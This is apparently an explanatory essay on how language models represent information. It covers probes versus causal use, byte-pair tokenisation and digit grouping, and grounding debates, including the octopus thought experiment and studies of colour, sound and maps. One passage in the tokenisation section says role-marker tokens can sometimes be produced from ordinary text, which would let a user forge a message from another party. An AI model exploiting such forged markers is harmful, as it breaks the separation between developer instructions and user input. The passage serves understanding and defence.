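Correlations can make a model appear to pass the first two tests. Suppose that half the cups are red and that notes of either colour are right 90% of the time. A system that only reads the note still can't distinguish RR from RB. But a probe that recovers the note's colour from the system's internal activity will also predict the cup's colour with 90% accuracy. The note provides about 0.53 bits of information about the cup, out of a possible 1. Testing the probe on cases where note and cup disagree reveals the problem, because it will get every cup wrong. This matters a great deal for models trained on text, because descriptions of the world are usually correlated with the world.

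### From represented to used

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding makes the last two tests more exact. Harding considers a language model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. To evaluate that explanation, Harding proposes three criteria for saying that internal activity represents a property. The activity must contain information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and the activity must be able to misrepresent the property.

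A successful probe shows that the information criterion is met, because its average error sets a lower limit on how much information the activity contains about the property. If the property has 1 bit of uncertainty and the probe's average error is 0.2 bits, the activity contains at least 0.8 bits about it. In the list above, "represented" means only that the activity contains such information, which is less than most philosophers mean by the word.

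The model meets the use criterion if its performance gets worse when researchers reduce the information about the property and leave the rest of the activity unchanged. Harding acknowledges that both reducing the information and preserving the rest are hard. Nobody knows in advance how the later layers read the information, so she wants the intervention to work against every plausible way of reading it. The same numbers also usually hold information about several properties, so removing information about one may damage information about another.

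Her third criterion is more contested. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects it, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain success or failure by themselves. The first two criteria seem to be enough for deciding whether a model makes a distinction. Misrepresentation matters when the model makes the distinction but gets a particular case wrong.

Experiments have confirmed that a system may represent a distinction without using it. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a 2021 study in which Elazar and colleagues removed a property from a language model's activity and measured the effect on its behaviour. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen directions. They found no correlation between how well a probe could detect a property and how much the model's task depended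 on it.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches between causality and decodability in both directions. They trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, to count one to ten black shapes on a blank background, and it learned to do so perfectly. The model computes its answer from one extra position, the CLS token, which gathers information from the patches. Huang and Chang trained probes to recover the count from individual positions. They also used activation patching, copying activity at chosen positions from a run on one image into a run on another, to see whether the answer changed to match the first image.

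By the middle layers, a probe could recover the count from the CLS token more than 90% of the time, but copying that token's activity changed the answer only in the final layers. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from the patches containing shapes. Yet copying the activity of a single shape's patches from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from one to two, even though both images contained that shape. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from these patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying their activity had no effect.

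The model's design partly explains the last result, since nothing in a patch can affect the answer after positions last exchange information. The middle-layer result is more informative because it means the model may still use a patch when a probe of it fails. The patch may pass on an intermediate signal that a probe trained on the final count can't detect. The model and its images are very simple, though Huang and Chang saw the same general pattern across twenty pairs of images.

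Even a probe that finds information the model uses may also rely on a lot of information the model ignores. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a model's activity into separate features and ranks them twice, by how much a probe relies on them and by how sensitive the model's output is to them. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed the output far more often than removing the same number of features that ranked high only on the probe's list.

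## What does a language model receive when it reads?

A tokeniser turns text into numbered units before a language model receives it, so the tokeniser determines which distinctions the model's input carries. Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, a compression method from 1994. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to language so that a translation program could handle words that weren't in its training data, such as new German compounds.

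### From letters to numbers

Byte-pair encoding starts with single letters. It counts every pair of adjacent units in a collection of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new unit, and repeats. Suppose the collection contains only "low" (5 times), "lower" (2), "newest" (6) and "widest" (3). The pairs "e" and "s" and "s" and "t" each occur nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". Ties go to the pair counted first, so "e" and "s" are joined into "es".

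| Merge | Pair (count) | low | lower | newest | widest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | l o w | l o w e r | n e w e s t | w i d e s t |
| 1 | e + s (9) | l o w | l o w e r | n e w es t | w i d es t |
| 2 | es + t (9) | l o w | l o w e r | n e w est | w i d est |
| 3 | l + o (7) | lo w | lo w e r | n e w est | w i d est |
| 4 | lo + w (7) | low | low e r | n e w est | w i d est |

(Sennrich and colleagues also mark the end of each word, which changes the order of the merges. The example leaves this out.)

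The vocabulary now has fourteen units, the ten original letters and four merged ones. If we number them from 0 in the order they appeared, "low" is 13 and "est" is 11. The word "lowest" never occurred in the collection, but the tokeniser can build it by applying the same merges in the same order, and the model receives 13, 11. The number 11 doesn't show that its unit ends in "t", which is number 7. Three more merges would turn "newest" into a single unit, number 16, so it would no longer share the number 11 with "lowest", even though both words end in "est".

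Real vocabularies are much larger. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) lists 50,257 tokens for GPT-2, 128,256 for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma. Many tokenisers start from bytes instead of letters. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and UTF-8, the usual text encoding, uses one byte for an unaccented English letter and up to four for other characters.

Token boundaries often don't match the structure of words. GPT tokenisers usually attach a space to the word after it, so a word can have different tokens at the start of a text and in the middle of a sentence. *What do tokens know about their characters* (Kaushal and Mahowald, 2022) gives the example of "dictionary", which is one token with a space in front but becomes "d" and "ictionary" without it. The misspelling "dicionary" becomes "d", "icion" and "ary".

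The model uses each number to look up an embedding, but the embeddings don't show the order of the tokens. Attention compares tokens in pairs and would give a pair the same score wherever the two tokens stood, so models also need information about position. The original transformer added a different pattern of numbers to the embedding at each position. Many newer models instead rotate the lists of numbers that attention compares, by an angle that grows with position, so that a pair's score depends partly on how far apart the tokens are. This distance is counted in tokens, so two figures that sit one above the other in a printed table may be dozens of tokens apart for the model.

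### What drops out and what comes in

Printing a word in bold, in red or in another typeface doesn't change its characters, so every version produces the same tokens, and no amount of training would let the model tell them apart. Formatting reaches the model only if someone writes it in characters, such as the tags in a web page. Layout reaches it as spaces and line breaks. Tokens don't record sound. "Lead" the metal and "lead" the verb are pronounced differently but are the same token, so the model can only distinguish them by context, and the numbers for "two" and "too" don't show that the words sound alike.

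Spelling is a different case. A tokeniser that starts from bytes is normally reversible, so software can turn the tokens back into exactly the original text, and two different spellings never produce the same sequence of tokens. By Ay and Löhr's definition, the model's input therefore contains enough information to answer "does this word contain two r's?" But no simple rule converts the token numbers into letters, so the model has to learn the spelling of each token separately, from whatever hints appear in its training text. Von Uexküll's point that signs need not resemble things applies here, but some signs make a distinction much harder to learn than others do.

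Some older tokenisers lose characters because they replace any character outside their vocabulary with a single "unknown" token. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* that the model FlanT5 loses more than a tenth of the text this way for 42% of the languages they tested.

A model also receives distinctions that a human reader can't see. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look identical in print but have different bytes. A space at the end of a line is invisible on paper but may be a separate token. Developers add special tokens, which the tokeniser handles separately from ordinary text. One typically marks the beginning of the input. In a chatbot, others mark where the developer's instructions, the user's message and the model's reply begin and end, and the chat window hides them. People can usually tell who is speaking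 from a voice, a face or the layout of a page, but a chatbot relies heavily on these markers because the instructions, the user's words, its own earlier replies and the output of any tools all arrive in one stream.

The markers work only if ordinary text can't produce them. Land and Bartolo found signs that it sometimes can. Several models' training data had apparently contained special tokens that should never have appeared there. The likely cause is that programmers write the names of these tokens in code and guides, and some tokenisers then convert the names into the tokens themselves. If a tokeniser did this with role markers, a user could forge a message from someone else.

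### Tokens that mean nothing to the model

A model can also receive a token that it has not learned to respond to. Developers usually train the tokeniser separately, often on a smaller collection of text than the model's, so it may create tokens for strings that hardly ever occur in the model's training text. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp" with a space in front, apparently a Reddit username. Such tokens can make a model produce garbled or invented text.

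Land and Bartolo searched models' weights for under-trained tokens. In many models, training changes a token's input embedding only when the token appears, except that some developers also shrink all the weights slightly during training. The embedding of an unseen token therefore stays close to its small starting values or shrinks towards zero. Other models use the same table for input and output, and for these they measured how closely each token's embedding resembled those of tokens known to be unused. They then prompted the model to repeat each of the 2% of tokens that seemed most likely to be under-trained, and counted a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more.

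Confirmed under-trained tokens typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. A comparison of three models suggests that a mismatch between the tokeniser's training text and the model's is an important cause. GPT-2 Medium had 49 under-trained tokens. GPT-J, which uses the same tokeniser but trained on text less like the tokeniser's, had 200. GPT-NeoX, whose tokeniser and model trained on the same collection, had 10. A model receives these tokens as reliably as any others but can do little with them, much like an animal with a working sense organ that never became connected to an action.

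### How spelling gets back in

The embeddings of ordinary tokens contain a surprising amount of information about which letters the tokens contain. Kaushal and Mahowald took embeddings from a model's lookup table, before any attention, and trained a probe for each letter of the alphabet to predict whether a token contains it. Half the tokens in each test set contained the letter. They never split forms of the same word between the training and test data, so a probe couldn't get "stocks" right just by having learned "stock".

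The probes scored 93.7 out of 100 on GPT-J's embeddings and 84.3 on GPT-2's, using a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. On random embeddings they scored 48.4, about what guessing would achieve. Probes on a multilingual model's embeddings also did well above chance on Cyrillic, Arabic and Devanagari letters.

Nobody shows the model which letters a token contains, so the information must come from how people use words. The most frequent tokens weren't the easiest to probe, as they should have been under the simplest explanation, that the training text sometimes spells words out, as in "t h e". Grammar explains some of the result. About 12% of English words contain a "y", compared with 85% of adverbs, so a model that has learned which words are adverbs has also learned something about their spelling. Yet probes that received only grammatical categories and types of name scored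 at most 61.2.

Kaushal and Mahowald think much of the rest comes from the uneven way words are cut into tokens. In a large collection of text, a long word, with all its forms and misspellings, can be split in more than 200 ways. A model predicts such text better if it links a whole token to the fragments that spell the same word, and knowing the letters is a general way to do that. To test the idea, they trained simple word embeddings on text after randomly changing how 5% of the words were split. The probe score rose from 63.2 to 66.0, but it fell to 62.3 when they did this to half the words. These results support the idea only modestly, because the gain was small and the embeddings were far simpler than GPT-J's.

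### Counting letters

The probes test only whether a letter is present, and counting or locating letters requires more. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) sampled 175,000 strings of four to ten characters and asked seven language models questions such as how often "s" occurs in "mississippi" and where the first "e" is in "cheese". GPT-4o, the best of them, counted a given letter correctly 89.5% of the time but found its first position only 64.7% of the time. The averages for all seven models were 77.3% and 43.6%.

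People often blame tokenisation for such errors, and Uzan and Pinter's results support this for locating letters but much less for counting them. Models located a letter correctly less often when the token containing it was longer, which suggests that long tokens hide the order of their letters. In counting, the number of tokens in a word made almost no difference (an average correlation of −0.05 with being right). The number of times the letter occurred mattered more (−0.31), with models doing worse when it occurred more often. However, every word in the test passed through a tokeniser, so comparing words with few tokens to words with many can't show how well the same model would count if it had received letters from the start.

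A model can also score well without counting letters. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that small open models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families scored close to the 33% expected from random answers. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1" regardless of the word. That strategy would do well on ordinary words, where most letters occur only once.

The recent evidence on leading chatbots is mostly anecdotal. They used to fail when users asked how many r's are in "strawberry". TechRadar (2026) reports that ChatGPT's official account announced on 28 April 2026 that the chatbot could now answer this correctly, and that users promptly got it to fail with "cranberry". Similarly, *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that in November 2025 ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answered the original question correctly but could fail on slight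 variations, such as "strawberry" with an extra "r". The paper suggests that developers had trained the models on the famous question. Because its examples came from deliberate attempts to cause errors, they show that the weakness remained but not how common it was.

A model can often avoid the problem by first writing the word out letter by letter. Each letter then becomes its own token in the context window, and the model can count them one at a time. This is a small functional circle in which the model's output becomes its next input, much as the system in the cup example rewrote the note before reading it again. The spelling was already available in principle, but writing it out makes it easy for the model to use.

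### Digits in groups

The effect of tokenisation is easier to isolate in arithmetic, because an experimenter can change how a number splits without changing its value. The tokeniser of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cuts long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830/208/0. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) added commas to group the digits from the right, as people do, which gave 8/302/080. They gave each model 90 addition problems with numbers of seven to nine digits, along with eight worked examples. The commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

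The gain seems to come from the grouping itself, rather than from the familiarity of commas or the length they add. Commas are common in printed numbers, but dollar signs and hash signs in the same places worked about as well. Commas also lengthen the input and output, which gives the model more steps of computation, but extra spaces didn't produce the same gain, and neither did separators that kept the left-to-right grouping.

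When GPT-3.5 adds 8302080 and 3529456, it receives the numbers as 830/208/0 and 352/945/6 and has to write the answer, 11831536, as 118/315/36. The first groups, 830 and 352, add up to 1,183 with the carry from the next groups. But the answer's first token holds only three digits, so the 3 moves into the second token, and the rest of the answer no longer lines up with the inputs. GPT-3.5 solved only 8.25% of the problems in which the answer was longer than both numbers. In nearly all its wrong answers, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. Writing the numbers with commas makes the groups line up.

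The models could regroup the digits themselves. When the worked examples led GPT-3.5 to repeat the problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the problem already had commas. Adding commas only to the answer helped less. As with the spelled-out word, the model had to rewrite the problem in a better form and then read it again.

Newer models still make arithmetic errors that reflect how they split numbers into tokens. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2024 and 2025 to add pairs of numbers with 1 to 100 digits and write only the answer. GPT-5 did significantly better when the length was a multiple of three, so that the digits divided evenly into its three-digit groups. When models misaligned the two numbers, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 most often shifted one of them by three digits, while the Gemini models and Gemma 3 typically shifted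 it by one. Bie and colleagues attribute these shifts to the size of the models' digit tokens.

But tokenisation doesn't explain all the errors. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were failures to carry correctly, which looked like independent random slips. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run short programs did far better than the rest, and it failed only when it didn't use the tool or miscopied the result.

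Developers tokenise numbers in different ways. According to *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026), Llama 3, OLMo 2, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 have tokens for groups of several digits, while Mistral and Phi-3 use one token per digit. Grouping digits shortens the input, while single-digit tokens make numbers easier to line up.

### The same sentence in other languages

How finely a tokeniser splits text also depends on the language. Petrov and colleagues compared token counts for 2,000 Wikipedia sentences that people had translated into 200 languages. With GPT-4's tokeniser, Portuguese needed about 1.5 times as many tokens as English, Arabic 3 times and Burmese nearly 12 times. Shan, a language of Myanmar, needed 15 times as many, and one of its words for "you" takes nine tokens.

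A user who pays by the token therefore pays more for the same content in Shan and waits longer for it. A context window that holds fifteen pages of English also holds only about one page of Shan. In English, a token often covers a whole word. In Japanese, the same tokeniser needs three tokens per character for more than 65% of kanji, so a single token may represent only a third of a character. The same sentence can thus reach the model in coarse or fine pieces depending on its language, much as in Weber's compass experiment.

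These ratios depend on choices that developers make. Odia, an Indian language, needs 12.5 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4's tokeniser but only 1.2 times as many with the tokeniser of MuRIL, a model built for Indian languages. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* looked for causes by training about 7,000 tokenisers for 97 languages, each on a single language. Vocabulary size and the rules for splitting text before any merging affected the number of tokens, but the similarity between the tokeniser's training text and the test text did not. Choosing a suitable vocabulary size for each language reduced the differences considerably, whereas enlarging every vocabulary didn't remove them. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tools for comparing tokenisers, still names higher costs and worse performance for low-resource languages and non-Latin scripts as part of its motivation.

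### Bytes and pictures instead of tokens

A model that reads bytes doesn't need a tokeniser's merges. It needs only 256 basic units, and it receives the letters of an English word one by one. The main drawback is longer input, which becomes four times as long if a token covers four bytes on average. The computation for attention grows with the square of the length, so it increases sixteenfold. Land and Bartolo noted in 2024 that byte models were typically much slower unless their design made up for it, and that few developers had adopted them.

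The usual remedy is to group the bytes inside the model. Small networks handle the bytes at the input and output, and a large transformer processes only the groups. Meta's Byte Latent Transformer starts a new group where the next byte is hard for a small model to predict, so predictable stretches form long groups. H-Net learns where to put the boundaries as the rest of the model trains. Both still divide text into groups, but the network can use the bytes when it forms each group, whereas a tokeniser replaces them with an arbitrary number.

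Encoding text as bytes also puts some languages at a disadvantage. Petrov and colleagues found that the same text takes over four times as many bytes in Burmese or Tibetan as in Chinese. Bytes also don't restore anything that was missing from the characters, such as typeface or sound.

Supplying text as an image restores the typeface and layout. An encoder turns the picture of the page into embeddings, as it would a photograph. DeepSeek-OCR, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses this to shorten the input, because one embedding from the picture can stand for several text tokens. The more it compresses the page, the more characters it misreads. In a small or blurred picture, "modern" and "modem" may be impossible to tell apart, whereas different spellings always produce different inputs when text is supplied as bytes.

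## What can a model learn about colour, sound and touch from text alone?

A model trained only on text receives no colour, sound or texture, even if its tokeniser preserves every letter. It receives the word "red" as a number that tends to occur near certain other numbers. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that no amount of such training can teach a model what the word means. Their argument started a continuing dispute and is a good guide to what the experiments on colours, sounds and places can settle.

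### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and "meaning" for the relation between a form and something outside language, in particular what the speaker wants to get across. In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it's good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

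Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt turned out, the octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it falls back on "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say in similar exchanges. A may be satisfied with this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally a bear chases A, who has some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. Here the octopus fails, because the answer depends on what sticks and bears are like. (Bender and Koller put the question to GPT-2, a language model of the time, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!")

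They argue that more messages wouldn't help, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This is the weakest step in the argument, because a system that finds patterns doesn't need to memorise every case, just as a child who has learned to add can handle sums she hasn't seen before. Experiments are needed to find out whether the patterns in text extend to things like sticks and bears.

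Their claim is also narrower than its critics often suggest. It covers only models trained on form alone. They exempt models that also train on photographs, or on code together with its inputs and outputs. They accept that a text-only model learns "some reflection" of meaning, including which words are similar. Today's chatbots could probably give A some usable advice about the bear, but many have trained on images and nearly all on human ratings, so their success wouldn't directly refute the argument.

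### A connection through other people

The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reply that text already connects a model to the world because the people who wrote it live in it. They distinguish five things that writers have called grounding and argue that only the connection between a representation and the thing it is about matters here. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that this is the kind of grounding that matters but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

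They then set two conditions for such a connection. The first is that an internal state must carry information about the thing, though that information may be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because information about it has passed from person to person, starting with someone who handled it. A model trained on human writing also receives its information this way.

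The other condition is a history of selection, meaning that the state must exist because carrying that information was useful. This history makes error possible because it gives the state a function. Cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, so a cell that fires when there is no edge is in error. Training a model to predict the next token seems to give its internal states a function that concerns only text. But developers usually train chatbots further on people's rankings of their answers, which are based partly on truthfulness. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this training preserves the states that help produce true answers, so a false answer is a failure to perform a function that concerns the world.

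It's not obvious that the ratings do this. Raters reward answers that seem true to them, and they may know no more about uranium than the model does. The model's job could then be to say what raters believe, which is a fact about people. This differs from saying what is true whenever raters are wrong, and Coelho Mollo and Millière need a way to tell which of the two the model has been trained to do.

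A language model may have some connection to the world even though it lacks senses. Suppose implants recorded everything millions of people see, hear, feel and do, and a model learned to predict the next five seconds of those recordings. It would have data from every sense, but like a language model, it would only have received records of other people's dealings with the world. If it still had some connection to the world, a text-only model might have one too, though a weaker one, because text records less. Sensory data would then add information, but the connection would be possible without it.

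Others dispute that meaning requires a connection to things. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that meaning comes largely from conceptual role, which is how a system's internal states relate to one another. Durt takes the opposite view in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, and discusses an example from the computer scientist Christopher Manning, in which someone who has never heard a shehnai learns part of what the word means by being told that it is like a traditional Indian oboe. Durt answers that this works because the person already understands some of the other words, and that a reader who knew "shehnai" only by its relations to further unknown words would learn nothing.

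Even so, Durt thinks that language models compensate remarkably well for the context they lack, because their training texts contain patterns of how people deal with each other and with things. Krämer, in *How should the generative power of Large Language Models (LLMs) be interpreted?*, calls chatbots "meaning-blind" but argues that the token statistics they work with contain a good deal of society's knowledge. So people who disagree about whether models understand anything may still expect much the same performance from them.

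Bender and Koller make one testable prediction. The octopus may learn that "red" is used like "orange", but it "would not be able to pick out the referent of a word" from a set of objects. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that how people use words partly follows how things are arranged, so a model's internal activity should mirror that arrangement where usage follows it closely. Both sides therefore expect a model to group colour words sensibly, but they disagree about how closely this connects the model to the colours themselves.

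### The shape of colour

Colour is a convenient test because psychologists have measured its structure. The CIELAB system represents each colour as a point whose three coordinates give its lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between blue and yellow. The distance between two points corresponds to how different the colours look to people.

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared this space with the internal activity of three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. From an existing survey in which 51 Americans had named 330 colour samples, they took the 18 most common names and gave each the average position of the samples given that name. They then ran each name through the models in simple sentences such as "the skirt is red" and averaged the resulting activity. Finally, they ranked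 every pair of colours by similarity in each space and compared the two rankings.

The rankings matched better than chance. At its best layer, BERT scored 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, so the two rankings agreed on roughly 62% of comparisons. When Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours' positions, the match disappeared. BERT placed "violet" near "purple", "lavender" and "pink" and far from "olive" and "black", as people would, but the order within such clusters was unreliable. Warm colours fitted better than cool ones, and words used more often as ordinary adjectives also fitted better. Words that occur more in set phrases fitted worse, which makes sense because a colour word in a phrase such as "white wine" can be a poor guide to the colour itself.

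In Abdou and colleagues' results, large models capture the structure only slightly better than simple word statistics do, although the researchers conclude that the advantage is marked. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed embedding, scored 0.23.

They also trained a linear map from the embeddings to the samples' positions in CIELAB. For BERT, the share of variance it explained was up to 0.76 higher than with shuffled positions. Much of this apparently stronger result may come from the people in the survey. Each sample received a weighted average of the embeddings of the names that people had given it. A sample that half of them called blue and half green would lie midway between the two words, whatever the embeddings of those words were, so human judgment had already placed similar samples close together. This would explain why simple counts of neighbouring words also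 scored 0.70 to 0.72, and why BERT still averaged 0.73 when it received each colour word on its own, although its similarity ranking then had almost no relation to the real one. The comparison of similarities is better evidence, and it shows a rough colour space.

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) came closer to testing the octopus thought experiment. They asked whether a text-only model that learns what a few words refer to can work out the rest. For directions, they wrote small grids of zeros with a single 1 and labelled each grid by the position of the 1, such as "northeast". For colours, they labelled sets of three numbers giving the amounts of red, green and blue light, so (255, 0, 0) was "red". The prompt might contain the basic colours and many shades of red, and the model then had to name a shade of blue.

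A model could have memorised such codes from web pages. To rule this out, Patel and Pavlick also rotated the whole space, so that "red" labelled a different colour but the relations between colours stayed the same. Similarly, a person who has been misled about which way is north can still infer where south would be. In a third condition, they assigned the labels at random, which destroyed the relations as well. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-3, the largest model they tested, on words that were not in the prompt.

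| Domain | True labels | Rotated | Random | Guessing within the domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| 367 colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | about 0% |

GPT-3 did about as well with rotated labels as with true ones, so it was using relations between the words. The four smaller GPT-2 models mostly did no better than guessing on directions. GPT-3's accuracy was low, even with generous scoring that counted "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red". But its errors were often near misses, such as "maroon" for dark red.

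The rotated worlds also support Bender and Koller on one point. If GPT-3's knowledge fits a false compass as well as the true one, that knowledge alone can't determine which is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede this, and say that a matching structure can't ground a representation by itself because such matches are too easy to find. However, a few labelled examples are enough to identify the true compass, even for words outside the examples. So the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut when it first surfaced, but it might not need to be shown every object on the island.

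Something similar may hold for real images. In a study cited by Coelho Mollo and Millière, Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard compared 12 models trained only on text with 14 trained only on images. The two groups' representations of concepts were arranged similarly enough for a linear map to connect them, and larger models matched more closely.

### Judging sounds and tastes

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) studied models' answers rather than their internal activity. They gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 descriptions of two stimuli, such as two colour codes, along with three examples of human ratings, and asked how similar the stimuli were. They averaged ten answers for each pair and compared the averages with people's judgments. Four of the six domains they tested involve hearing, and none involves touch.

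| Domain | Stimuli | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones across two octaves | 0.92 (GPT-4) |
| Loudness | 8 tones, 71.1 to 74.6 decibels | 0.89 (GPT-3.5) |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 (GPT-4) |
| Consonants | 16 recorded consonants | 0.57 (GPT-4) |
| Taste | 10 flavours, such as salt and quinine | 0.54 (GPT-3.5) |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | 0.42 (GPT-3.5) |

GPT-4's low figure for consonants is about as good as the data allow, because the human raters didn't agree closely. When Marjieh and colleagues split them into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at only 0.46, compared with 0.90 for pitch. The consonant and pitch ratings were new, so the models can't have seen them in training, whereas the other four sets came from published studies.

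The highest correlations are in the domains where a stimulus can be written as a number on a physical scale. A program that has never heard a sound can work out that 71 decibels is closer to 72 than to 74 by comparing the numbers. Instruments can't be compared this way, so the model has to rely on what people have written about how, for example, an oboe sounds. The ranking in the table may therefore partly reflect how easily the stimuli in each domain can be expressed as numbers.

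Nearness on a scale doesn't fully explain the models' ratings. People hear two notes an octave apart as more alike than notes slightly closer together, and the models' similarity ratings also jumped at the octave. When asked to explain its ratings, GPT-4 mentioned octaves and frequency ratios, which suggests that it may have applied music theory learned from text. That would still count as knowledge about sound, although listeners acquire it differently.

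GPT-4 had trained on images as well as text, so its result for colour isn't strictly evidence of what a model can learn from text alone. But the images don't seem to explain that result, because GPT-4's lead over the other two models was no larger for colour (0.15) than for pitch (0.16), and all three models' results for colour had a correlation above 0.6 with people's.

In a second experiment, Marjieh and colleagues had people and models name 330 colours, in English and in Russian, from a list of 15 words. Russian has separate everyday words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*). GPT-4 received the same colour codes in both languages, and in Russian it divided the blues as Russian speakers do, though with the boundary in a different place. *Goluboy* was its main choice for 33 colours, compared with 26 for people. The way GPT-4 groups colours therefore depends on the language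 of the prompt as well as the colour code. Its groupings in English scored 0.59 for agreement with the human participants, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical. An earlier laboratory study of people scored 0.73 against the same participants. GPT-4 also used turquoise more than people did, as its main choice for 46 colours, compared with 15.

### Touch and movement

Judging similarity within one sense is a narrow test. Psychologists also ask people how strongly they experience a thing through each sense. "Thunder", for example, should score high for hearing and low for taste. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) gave this task to several GPT models. The models' ratings, apart from those of GPT-3.5, generally followed the human pattern, and larger models came closer to it. But GPT-4o rated hearing, touch and the inner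 sense of the body higher than people did, and GPT-4 often gave vision the maximum score.

In the same year, however, Xu and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that language models match people less closely on the sensory features of concepts than on non-sensory features, and least closely on motor features, which concern how people use their bodies to interact with a thing.

This doesn't contradict the high correlations for pitch and colour. Those tests measured how points within one domain relate to each other, and text contains plenty about that, including tables and theories. Ratings of movement depend on facts that people rarely need to write down. Recipes include the step of cracking an egg but not how hard to grip it, because readers know that from using their hands. If this explains the weaker results for movement, more text of the same kind will help only slowly, and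 instructions for people who lack the skill, such as physiotherapy notes, would help more than their share of the text suggests. The explanation also fits umwelt theory, in which what an object means to an animal depends on what the animal can do with it.

### People who have never seen colour

Marjieh and colleagues compare the models with people blind from birth, who can also acquire a rich understanding of colour through language. Such people can know that orange is closer to red than to green, that polar bears are white and that a ripe banana is yellow. Like the models, they learn this from the words of people who can see. It is reasonable to call this knowledge of colour, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss a model's colour space merely because the model can't see.

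A model can know a lot about a part of the world that it can't perceive. A blind person who knows all the relations between colours still has to be told whether the cup on the table is red, and so does a text-only model. What the model learned about red in training is stored in its weights, but the colour of this particular cup is a distinction in its umwelt only if the input conveys it.

The comparison fails in other respects, because a blind person has only one sense fewer than most people, while a text-only model has none. By touching a dog, a blind person can learn its shape, size and the feel of its coat, and needs other people only to learn its colour. Touch can even reveal something about colour, since dark surfaces get hotter in the sun. A blind person can also compare colour with what they perceive through other senses, such as sound. Sounds vary in strength and in how closely they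 resemble each other, so "bright" and "similar" still have some meaning for a blind person when they apply to light.

Blind people also learn words around other people and the things the words refer to. Bender and Koller review research on how children acquire language, much of which suggests that joint attention is important, when child and adult attend to the same thing and both know it. Dutch children who watched German television by choice didn't learn German from it. A parent who puts a cup into a blind child's hand and says "here's your red cup" provides the word and the object together, and the child can ask questions, whereas the model gets only the sentence.

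So the example of blindness shows that language can convey the structure of a missing sense to someone who already experiences the world through other senses. It doesn't show that language alone can provide all of that experience, which is Durt's point about the shehnai. Evidence about a domain that no single sense supplies may be more useful on that question.

### Maps and dates

Most people learned where Los Angeles is at least partly from other people, and a language model could learn a map of places this way too. To look for such a map, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave the names of 39,585 places to Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. They recorded the models' internal activity at the last token of each name and trained linear probes to predict the place's latitude and longitude from it.

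In the largest model, the probe accounted for 91% of the variation in position among names it hadn't trained on. The figure was 86% for places in the United States but only 36% for places within New York City, many of which are obscure. Similar probes accounted for 84% of the variation in the years historical figures died and 89% in the release dates of songs, films and books. More complicated probes did only slightly better. Asking the model for a place's coordinates made almost no difference, so the model seems to compute the location whenever the name appears in its input.

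Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the map's geography could come from the probe rather than the model. If the model's activity recorded only which country a place is in, the probe could learn where each country lies during its own training, and would then put every French town in the middle of France.

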